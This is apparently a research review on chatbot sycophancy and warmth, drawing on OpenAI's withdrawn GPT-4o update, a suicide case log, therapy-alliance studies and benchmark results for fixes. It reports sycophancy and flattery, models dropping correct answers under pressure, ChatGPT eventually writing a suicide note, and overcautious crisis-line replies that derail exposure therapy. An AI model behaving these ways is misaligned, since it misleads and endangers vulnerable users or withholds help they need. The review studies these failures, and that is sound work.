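OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also suspected that the ratings had made the sycophancy worse.

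The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

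OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a quality such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update brought flattery, encouragement of anger and support for impulsive acts all at once, but this does not show that they come from a single disposition. The update changed several things together, and OpenAI did not report separate measurements of warmth and harmful compliance. A thumbs-up rewards everything the user liked about a reply, which may include both its kindness and its agreement, so two separate traits would also have risen together.

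The update was in use for only about four days, while the dated logs in Moore and colleagues' study cover between one year and almost three years, so most of the sycophancy in those logs must have come from versions that OpenAI did not withdraw. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Restoring an older version would not fix this if that version had the same fault.

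Claude's users seem to have similar preferences. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Thumbs-down ratings are therefore a poor way to detect delusions, since users who have come to believe one are likely to be satisfied with the conversation.

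These preferences do not necessarily carry over into the model. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. So this reward model did not reproduce the users' preference, but training Claude with it would not have removed such replies.

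### What transcripts and lawsuits can establish

The most serious claims about chatbots and suicide come from lawsuits. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The lawsuits give one side's account of what caused the harm. A transcript is better evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but even a complete one cannot establish why someone died.

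One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. That person had declared love for the chatbot and believed that AI was sentient. One log is not enough to determine how much the closeness contributed to the delusion, or the delusion to the death.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the withdrawn update. She had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry, and her best friend found the conversations months after her death. Her parents chose not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800-page log with NPR, whose report MPR News published.

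When a user told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it responded warmly, calling her brave for sharing them, then advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact a crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one the third time she asked.

ChatGPT had also been warm when it directed her to a crisis line, so warmth alone does not explain this harmful assistance well. It had already responded to her suicidal thoughts, so it had not simply missed the danger. Her repeated requests may have mattered more. Yao and colleagues found that trained models often abandon even correct answers when a user merely objects, and they may abandon refusals similarly.

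Rottenberg may also have been harmed in a way that involved no compliance. She had not told her parents, her best friend or her human therapist how serious things were, and came to confide only in ChatGPT. Its advice to seek help was sound, but she did not act on much of it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the situation called for exploring why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. A test that scores only whether a model endorses or assists self-harm would have passed the reply that referred her to a crisis line.

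Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have confided in someone, and might still be alive. The log of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT cannot confirm this, because it does not show what she would have told other people if she had never used the chatbot.

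## What human therapy shows about warmth and disagreement

Psychotherapists also grow close to people in despair, and they train in how to disagree with clients without losing their trust. They could not do this if warmth always brought agreement. Research on therapy therefore bears on whether warmth is possible without agreement, although what people can learn is only indirect evidence about language models.

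### The working alliance

The relationship between therapist and client is usually called the working alliance, a term from psychoanalysis. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) extended the term to every kind of therapy and divided the alliance into three parts. Therapist and client agree on goals, such as being able to leave the house alone, and on tasks, such as keeping a daily record of worries. They also form a bond of trust and attachment.

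Only the bond between therapist and client resembles rapport with an assistant. The two may disagree before they agree on goals, because many clients arrive convinced that all their troubles come from outside. Bordin describes psychodynamic therapists using the early sessions to draw attention to the client's own part in those troubles. A therapist who accepted every client's first account could not propose working on that part as a goal.

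*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety. The client trusted his therapist as the expert and wanted to be told what to do, but he considered his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist thanked him for his trust and said they needed a common understanding instead. The client turned out to be afraid of looking honestly at a wilder side of himself, and unsure whether to show his wife the diary. The therapist took both worries seriously and kept the goals of the treatment in view.

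### Whether the alliance helps

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and therapy outcomes, which means the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance would also have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation.

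This does not prove that a good alliance helps clients improve. Clients who are already improving may think more highly of their therapists, and researchers cannot ethically assign people to a therapist who will get on badly with them. The correlation is 0.30 for alliance ratings from near the end of therapy but only 0.22 for ratings from the first five sessions, when there has been less improvement to influence them. However, in 66 studies that also adjusted for factors such as how ill clients were at the start, the adjustment lowered the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22.

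In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) followed 5,350 clients from 17 studies through their first seven sessions. They compared each client's sessions with one another, so stable differences between clients could not explain the results. A better alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance. The most natural reading is that each influences the other, though a change in the client's life could still affect both.

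It is less clear which part of the alliance helps clients improve. *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* compared online and face-to-face therapy for depression. In the face-to-face group, clients who rated agreement on tasks highly midway through treatment tended to have fewer symptoms at the end (a correlation of −0.52). The correlation for the bond was −0.21, which was not statistically significant. The trial was small, so the difference may be due to chance, and none of the ratings predicted improvement when the researchers calculated it another way.

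Studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder suggest how tasks could matter. In treatment, clients face what they fear without performing their rituals. According to *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, three of eight studies found that the alliance helped entirely because clients with a stronger alliance did more of these exercises. Some recent studies with the most frequent ratings found that the alliance had no effect on symptoms. If the alliance works mainly by helping people do unpleasant things, a bond that comes with no demands would lack the useful part.

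### Accepting the person and questioning the plan

Several schools of therapy teach ways to combine acceptance with challenge. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, wanted therapists to offer acceptance, empathic understanding and congruence (summarised in *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses*). Acceptance means valuing clients whatever they feel, including hatred or hopelessness, but it does not require approving of their plans. Congruence means being genuine, which rules out flattery such as praising a plan the therapist thinks is disastrous.

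Marsha Linehan built dialectical behaviour therapy around the same tension. She developed it for people who were often suicidal, many of whom took constant pressure to change as proof that nobody understood them. Acceptance alone left them as miserable as before. Therapists using it therefore pair validation with work on change, and they validate only what makes sense. Ruth's exhaustion makes sense after months of treatment that hasn't helped. There is much less evidence for her belief that her friends ring only out of duty, so a therapist would acknowledge how lonely the belief makes her without confirming it.

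Motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, handles disagreement less directly. People who are undecided tend to defend whichever side the therapist attacks, so the therapist asks about the client's own reasons for changing and repeats them back. But a therapist who summarised only Ruth's reasons for leaving the clinic would help her talk herself into it, without ever endorsing the plan. Chatbots may do this by accident, since more than a third of the chatbot messages in Moore and colleagues' logs restated what the user had just written.

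Even skilful disagreement can damage the alliance. Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran studied these breakdowns, which they called ruptures. Some clients confront the therapist with a complaint, while others withdraw by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing too readily. To repair a rupture, the therapist brings it up, asks what happened and admits any part they played in it. The therapist and client can then change the task, or the therapist can explain better why it is worth doing.

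*Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures* analyzed the records of 221 clients at a training clinic. Disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely than a weakening bond to lead to a rupture. Therapists can therefore expect trouble when they challenge a plan, even if the client likes them.

Suppose Ruth tells a therapist at the clinic that she plans to stop treatment. "You've been coming here for months and you feel no better," he says. "I'd be sick of it too." Ruth asks if he agrees with her. He says he agrees that the treatment isn't working, but he doesn't think she should stop, and he would worry about her having nobody to talk to. Ruth looks at the floor and says it doesn't matter.

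He could retreat and tell her that it's her decision, or repeat his advice more firmly. Instead he says, "I think I lost you just then. Did I sound like everyone else?" She says he did. He apologises and asks what she wants to go quiet. Ruth says that every Sunday she has to pretend to her friends that she is fine. He asks directly whether she has thought about ending her life. She says she hasn't, and he makes sure she knows whom to call if that changes. By the end of the session she has agreed to tell one friend the truth on Sunday, and he has agreed to review the treatment with her.

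The therapist validated Ruth's pain but never endorsed her plan, and he didn't win the argument. They found a shared goal, that she should no longer have to pretend. In contrast, the trained models that Yao and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers when a user merely objected. Giving in ends the disagreement but leaves the reason for the objection unexplored.

### When therapists go along

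Therapists sometimes fail at this too. In collusion, therapist and client tacitly agree to avoid what the therapy ought to address. A therapist may collude because they like the client, dread an angry scene or fear that the client will leave. The sessions stay pleasant, but the client makes no progress. Ruth's therapist could collude without praising her decision, by talking about her week and never mentioning her missed appointments.

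Bordin described something similar in a footnote about prisons. He wrote that staff and inmates typically settle on an alliance to get through their relationship "with as little upset as possible". They agree on a goal and both do their part, so the alliance is strong by the formal definition, even though it isn't directed at change.

Clinicians recognise the pattern in chatbots. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) tested three small open mental-health chatbots with simulated clients and found 67 different ways for a conversation to go wrong. In the most common, with 19 cases, the chatbot kept validating the client's hopelessness without offering another perspective or a way to cope. Each reply looked kind on its own. The search deliberately steered towards failures, so the counts don't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

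Three mental-health practitioners then read 12 of the transcripts, and all three found the endless validation concerning. One compared the chatbots, which failed to notice indirect signs of crisis, to "undertrained peer counselors who focus on validation but miss escalation cues". The comparison suggests human counselors also have to learn to do more than comfort people.

### Bonds with chatbots

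People report alliances with software. Chandra and colleagues cite a study in which 18 of 24 users of Woebot and Wysa, two mental-health chatbots, described a bond with the program. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that reported alliance scores for Woebot, Wysa and a third chatbot, Tess, are comparable to those for human therapists.

The objection is that this is a pseudo-alliance, because only one party has a stake in it. Chandra and colleagues warn that users who feel a bond may overestimate how much care a chatbot can provide. A defender could answer that the bond should be judged by whether the user gets better. Suhas and colleagues cite a 210-person trial in which the chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also cite a review of 18 chatbot trials, which found small benefits that had largely disappeared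 three months later. Neither result shows that the bond caused the improvement.

Alliance questionnaires have a more specific weakness when the therapist is a chatbot. One typical item reads, "We agree on what is important for me to work on." If Ruth wants to work on needing nobody, an assistant that accepts this at once will score as highly as a therapist who spent three sessions negotiating a better goal. Flückiger and colleagues stress that agreement on goals doesn't mean automatically accepting the client's. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish negotiated agreement from automatic acceptance, so sycophancy could raise the goal score as well as the bond score.

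Self-reports have other problems even in therapy between people. Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents*, note that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, or give the answer that seems polite. Trained observers avoid this problem but can't see what the client feels. An observer could at least check whether a chatbot ever questioned a goal and whether it held its position after the user objected.

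There is also evidence that an alliance with software works differently. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* compared online self-help programmes with no human support, written support and video support. Users understood the questions about the alliance similarly in all three. A stronger, faster-growing alliance predicted fewer symptoms in the programme with video support, but the alliance had no consistent relationship with the outcome in the other two. The programmes were not chatbots and their users had only mild distress, so the finding may not apply to someone like Ruth.

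A chatbot that remembers its users could keep track of shared goals. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tested this with 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 real people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory, and most had a crisis halfway through. After a crisis, the assistant often recommended steps that the user wasn't ready for, particularly when recovery had stalled. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it frequently left out follow-up and planning. Despite having the facts about the user's life, it did not do the joint work that Bordin described.

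### When caution obstructs therapy

An assistant that never colluded with anyone could still harm people by protecting them from things they need to face. Suhas and colleagues tested for this with two treatments. In prolonged exposure, which treats post-traumatic stress, clients describe a terrible memory aloud and stay with the fear until they learn they can bear it. If the therapist calms them too soon, they learn to avoid the memory instead. In cognitive restructuring, part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the therapist challenges an unhelpful thought and helps the client find a more balanced one.

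Four models replied to 250 moments from simulated exposure sessions and 146 restructuring exercises. The researchers also took 29 exercises about everyday things like housework and sleep and added a line in which the client mentioned thoughts of self-harm. Three other models scored the replies from 0 to 1. The exposure scores below come from the 175 moments that GPT-5.4 had classed as close to a crisis.

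| Model | Exposure: acknowledged distress | Exposure: appropriate | Exposure: followed the treatment | CBT: overall | CBT: overall, self-harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

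In one exposure session, a client was reliving a car crash. The reference answer was just to ask the client to rate their distress on a numerical scale. Qwen told the client that they were safe and should focus on breathing, and Gemini also suggested contacting emergency services if things got worse. When another client recalled being held hostage, Gemini gave instructions for surviving the siege. Across all the sessions, the judges flagged 274 replies for inappropriately bringing up crisis lines or emergency services, only two of them from Sonnet.

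The danger is real, but the paper's title claims more than its tests can support. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training but tested no model without it. They also argue that the same pattern appears in both treatments, but the results in their table differ between the two. Qwen and Gemini did badly in exposure therapy and were almost unaffected by talk of self-harm in CBT, while Sonnet was by far the best at exposure therapy and lost 12 points in CBT.

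Some of Sonnet's loss may not be a fault. When the client mentioned self-harm, 31% of Sonnet's replies were flagged by at least one judge for adding safety content. In those replies it typically acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. Sonnet had been instructed not to offer crisis resources unless the danger was imminent, so the judges marked this as interference. A human therapist would be expected to ask about such a remark, as Ruth's did. GPT-OSS-20B failed more clearly, leaving more than a quarter of these exercises unfinished.

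The most dramatic result has the weakest evidence. Three of the models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for appropriateness when clients were at imminent risk, but there were just six such cases, and the paper gives Sonnet's score for them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. The judges also disagreed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the exposure replies an average of 0.52 for appropriateness and GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged them as ordinary supportive conversation. No clinicians scored any replies.

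The exposure results still bear on the single-disposition hypothesis. Three of the models acknowledged the client's distress every time, yet their appropriateness scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. Models that acknowledge distress equally often can therefore differ greatly in whether they let a client do something hard, although acknowledging distress is a weak measure of warmth. On the other hand, telling a frightened client that they are safe is as much a way to soothe them as a safety precaution. A tendency to relieve the user's distress as quickly as possible could explain both this reassurance and the endorsement of Ruth's plan. It would not explain why models brought up crisis lines, because few people want to hear about those while reliving a memory.

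Whether comfort helps or harms also depends on what the two parties have agreed to do. A client who revisits a painful memory in exposure therapy has consented to the distress and has a therapist to help with what follows. Someone who describes the same memory to a general assistant has not agreed to exposure and has no therapist present, so the assistant may sensibly turn their attention to the room around them.

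### What carries over to assistants

Therapists show that one person can be warm and disagree with someone without losing the relationship. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, report that therapists who build stronger alliances with clients on average also get somewhat better results. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* treats building an alliance, including negotiating goals and tasks, as a skill students can learn. Neither source measures how well therapists disagree, so the evidence for that skill comes mostly from clinical practice.

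Closeness also doesn't have to strengthen false beliefs. *Therapy process factors in early psychosis* studied young people at high risk of psychosis. Those who reported a stronger alliance with their therapist after six months of therapy had milder psychotic symptoms and fewer distortions in their thinking. This is a correlation, and clearer thinking may have made it easier to get on with a therapist. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one in Moore and colleagues' logs, where people grew attached to chatbots that endorsed their delusions.

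None of this shows that warmth and harmful compliance are separate inside a language model, or even that they have separate origins in people. Collusion happens because therapists who care about a client feel an urge to go along with them, and training and supervision may teach therapists to resist that urge without removing it. Ibrahim and colleagues' proposal to train models on warm disagreement assumes that a model can learn the same resistance from examples. The model might instead learn only the phrasing, and produce the therapist's first reply to Ruth but give in as soon as she looked at the floor.

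## What attempted fixes change

The single-disposition hypothesis predicts that a fix that makes an assistant less compliant will also make it colder. Blunt fixes often reduce warmth, but at least one fix that was more careful did not.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The easiest fix to apply is an instruction. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another model played the user and adapted its pressure to each reply. Of the scenarios, 390 tested whether the model would give way, flatter or slant its advice. The other 110 tested whether it acknowledged what the user had shared, such as fear or grief, without distorting it or taking over the user's decisions.

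The researchers compared a plain prompt with a factual one, which told the model to put accuracy first. For four models, they also wrote a balanced prompt, which kept the rules about accuracy but asked for proportionate warmth. The table gives the percentage of conversations that an AI judge marked as failures.

| Model | Sycophancy: plain | Factual | Balanced | Validation failures: plain | Factual | Balanced |
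|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 28.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | – | 0.9 | 25.5 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | – | 26.4 | 40.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | – | 4.5 | 9.1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
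| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | – | 1.8 | 12.8 | – |

The factual prompt cut sycophancy sharply in every model. It also made every model fail more often to acknowledge what users had shared, although the increase was statistically significant in only five. Both changes happened in the same conversations. In the sycophancy scenarios, Gemini's rate of such failures rose from 3.1% to 30.5%.

This is weaker evidence for a single disposition than it looks, because the factual prompt also set a neutral tone, so the models were partly following instructions when they became colder. In tests of other wordings on 200 of the scenarios, a three-sentence prompt about accuracy still increased validation failures in three of four models, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth did so in two. Asking for accuracy alone therefore seems to make some models colder.

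The balanced prompt is the better test of whether the two can be separated. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models and left at most two validation failures in 110 scenarios. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also left more sycophancy than the factual prompt did.

With the plain prompt and no fix, Grok and GPT-6 Astra were about equally sycophantic, but Grok failed to validate users properly in 26.4% of the relevant scenarios and Astra in 0.9%. A model can evidently be less sycophantic than most without being cold.

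Pulipaka and colleagues also report that 94% of the sycophantic failures they could locate came after the first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would give 80%. The test's design explains part of the excess, because the most common failure was abandoning a position under pressure, which a model can hardly do before the user applies any. Biased first judgements need no pressure, and 17% of those appeared in the first reply, close to the 20% an even spread would give.

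The judge also quoted the clearest failure in each conversation rather than the earliest, so some failures began earlier than recorded. Still, the share rose steadily from 6% in the first reply to 31% in the fifth. The simulated users were pressing harder by then, so conversation length alone may not explain the rise.

The validation scores depend heavily on which model simulates the user. In a smaller test with the factual prompt, DeepSeek's validation failures rose from 17% to 42% when GPT-6 Astra replaced the usual, weaker simulator. The users Astra simulated restated their feelings over several turns, which gave a detached model more chances to ignore them. The researchers did not test the balanced prompt with these users.

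### Blocking a trait during training

Instructions don't change the model itself. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers can extract such a vector automatically from a written description of the trait. They can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

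The vectors also make preventative steering possible, in which researchers add the unwanted trait's vector during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of training conversations would move a model 3 units towards sycophancy. If the researchers add those 3 units, the model already fits the sycophantic part of the data, so training should change its weights little in that direction. Once they remove the vector, the model should be about as sycophantic as it was before training, but it will have learned whatever else the conversations taught.

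Researchers could test the single-disposition hypothesis directly by repeating Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training while adding a sycophancy vector. If the model still became warmer but no more agreeable, the two traits would be separable in training. If the vector also stopped the model from becoming warmer, the result would be harder to interpret, since a vector taken from warm, agreeable examples might itself contain some warmth.

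Suppressing sycophancy after training has had limited success in getting models to challenge people who ask for advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), steering OLMo 3 7B away from a sycophancy persona vector raised the rate at which it challenged people from 16% to only 20% of the cases that called for it. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive challenge raised the rate to 39%, but unwarranted challenges also rose, from 1% to 5%.

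### Training a model to challenge people well

Kumar and colleagues found that three leading models gave supportive, reassuring advice in 91–99.8% of 1,280 situations from Reddit, compared with 46% for the human replies. They next looked for training that would correct this, and the obvious option was to train a model on the human replies.

The training worked badly. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57–68% of the trained models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward. Where the human had been supportive, 27–31% of the trained models' replies offered comfort that accepted unsupported claims or bypassed the person's own judgement, compared with 12.5% of the original model's. People experienced in giving advice ranked each trained model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

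In the best of the 13 training recipes, the model wrote several replies to each situation, and the researchers trained it on the one whose approach was closest to that of a human reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward tone, understanding and honesty and to penalise harm and padding. The resulting model challenged people in 51% of the cases that called for it and 6.4% of those that didn't.

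On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's emotional validation fell from 4.36 to 3.57 and its acceptance of the user's framing from 4.68 to 3.92. The single-disposition hypothesis predicts that both will fall together. However, 159 human raters saw little change in how well the tone suited the situation, so the model may have dropped mostly surplus validation. The raters expected its advice to be more helpful in the longer term but also slightly more likely to cause harm (by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale). The AI judges had predicted less harm, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the increase.

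The study also bears on whether models fail because they miss what a situation calls for. A simple classifier that read the original model's activations before the model replied identified 75% of the cases where a constructive challenge was appropriate, but the model gave one in only 5% of those cases. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, though this does not show that the model could use it. Simple features of the text also contained much of the same information.

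Preference training can reduce another failure, in which the assistant offers comfort instead of useful advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on people who were distressed and also faced a practical constraint, such as having lost a job with two months of savings left. It scored replies by whether useful advice would remain if every purely supportive sentence were removed. Comfort displaced advice in 52.3% of replies after supervised fine-tuning but only 13.8% after preference training. Less comfort is not always an improvement, though, because models can also offer unrequested solutions to someone who wanted comfort. This opposite failure reached 41.9% in the worst of the 18 models tested.

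### Holding firm and changing one's mind

Users can't correct an assistant that never gives way. An assistant should reconsider its advice if Ruth shows it a letter from her doctor recommending that she end the treatment, but it has no new reason to if she only repeats that she wants to stop.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of change separately. In one test, the user pressed a model to abandon a correct answer without giving any evidence. In the other, a model that had answered wrongly received a note with evidence for the right answer. The researchers then used preference training to teach four small open models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both.

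Training against pressure made three of the models give way less often on all four sets of questions, but it usually also made them less likely to correct their mistakes when given good evidence. The worst example was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking test, where it gave way to pressure 33 percentage points less often but corrected its mistakes 54 points less often. Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave way before the training, did so more often on all four sets afterward.

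Ma and colleagues found such a trade-off in nine of the 12 cases where the training had reduced yielding, but their definition counts even small losses. In one of the nine, Llama 3.2 3B answered questions about little-known people and things. It accepted evidence 5 points more often when it came as a reference note and 1.2 points less often when the user presented it as their own claim. Training for both goals together improved both in nine of 16 cases, so the trade-off is common but avoidable.

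Ma and colleagues also found that the neurons and attention heads involved in giving way to pressure overlapped substantially with those involved in accepting evidence, and that the steering directions for the two behaviors were positively aligned. At least in these models, harmful agreement shares parts with a useful ability, which is a reason for caution about any fix that simply suppresses agreement. That caution applies whether or not agreement is also linked to warmth, which they did not measure.

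The factual prompt in FIGS showed no sign of this drawback. One FIGS scoring rule requires a model to revise its position when the user supplies good evidence, and none of the eight models broke it with either the plain or the factual prompt. These models were much larger than the ones Ma and colleagues retrained, and a prompt changes a model less than retraining does.

### What the model assumes the user wants

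Models may also agree too much because they misjudge what people are asking for. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about a user and score nine of them from 0 to 1, such as whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was in the right.

Models validated feelings more when they had assumed the user wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and accepted the user's framing more when they had assumed the user was right (0.47). *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the first comparison with five versions of a model. The correlation was weaker in the original version (0.31) and disappeared in a version with antisocial tendencies.

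Cheng and colleagues then found directions for these assumptions in two Llama models and steered along them. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted support reduced emotional validation. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made the models question the user's framing slightly more. A reward model's score for reply quality fell by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by a similar amount but lowered the quality score more, sometimes by half or more.

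The method had little effect on agreement with factual mistakes. Asking a model to state its assumptions could make its next reply more sycophantic, so adding that request to a prompt is not enough. The method reduced emotional validation most consistently, but some of that validation is warmth, and a general quality score cannot show whether the replies still felt kind.

It is less certain why models make these assumptions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn them from conversations between people, who want reassurance from each other more often than from an AI. For questions that implicitly asked for reassurance, participants chose emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time when the question was addressed to a person and 58% when it was addressed to an AI. However, some of the gap may exist because the first group judged what someone else was seeking, while the second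 imagined asking the question themselves.

Ruth does want comfort, so an assistant that assumed this would be correct, but it would still have to decide whether to endorse her plan. Correcting a model's assumptions can help when it wrongly assumes that someone asking for information wants reassurance, but much less when someone does want reassurance about a bad decision.

### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

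The largest published fix aimed at conversations like Ruth's is OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. The update was meant to improve the model's responses to self-harm, psychosis and emotional reliance on the AI. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to train and test the model. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the ones the model produced.

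OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's August and October versions by the percentage of their replies that did not break the company's rules.

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

The emotional reliance test is the closest to Ruth's situation, because OpenAI defines such reliance to include attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships. The improvement is large, but OpenAI built these tests from cases its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. The error rates also do not show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

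Clinicians found a smaller improvement. They judged that, compared with GPT-4o, the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. The table uses a different older model as its baseline, so its figures are not directly comparable with these. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI did not publish a separate score for warmth. Its sample replies are kind, but a company is likely to choose good examples. The results show that training can reduce harmful replies to people in distress, but they don't show whether the model's tone changed. In the same update, factual accuracy on a test of short questions fell from 46% to 44%.

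OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of difficult cases involving long conversations, but it did not explain whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. Even if 98% of replies were safe, a 30-reply conversation would have only about a 55% chance of containing no unsafe replies, assuming failures were independent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tougher tests, in which simulated users adapt to the model over extended conversations. These tests measure the share of safe replies, so a high score could still leave many conversations with at least one failure.

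A new model does not always improve on the last one. On the standard self-harm test in that system card, scores rose from 92.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 96.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 98.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell to 95.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that most of the declines across its tests were not statistically significant.

A later update addressed the possibility that models miss the danger. In May 2026 OpenAI described training ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of distress. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. Safe replies became 50% more common on the company's difficult test cases for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

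Better recognition made the model safer, as the missed-danger account predicts. Users also had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This fits the idea that recognition can improve without a loss of warmth, but it is weak evidence. ChatGPT is meant to use the summaries only when there is a serious safety concern, so they should hardly affect everyday chats. The summaries cover acute dangers such as suicide, so Ruth's wish to stop seeing her friends might not trigger one.

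OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports further progress in handling cases where the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request. The new model also refused harmless requests less often, so its greater safety did not come simply from refusing more. The overview gives no figures for self-harm or emotional reliance.

### Whether the training carries over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about results from tests that resemble the training. The researchers trained older Claude models on conversations in which an assistant advised people on ethical dilemmas. According to Kumar and colleagues, the replies explained the ethical choices to the user, and the training also included stories and documents about Claude's principles.

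Training on advice about other people's dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour when the models faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. Teaching the reasons for good behaviour therefore generalised better than teaching the behaviour alone.

The study did not test warmth or conversations with suicidal users, but it does suggest how developers could improve on Ibrahim and colleagues' proposal to train models on warm disagreement. A training example might explain why someone who cares about Ruth would question her plan, so that the model learns the reasons for the objection as well as a gentle way to phrase it.

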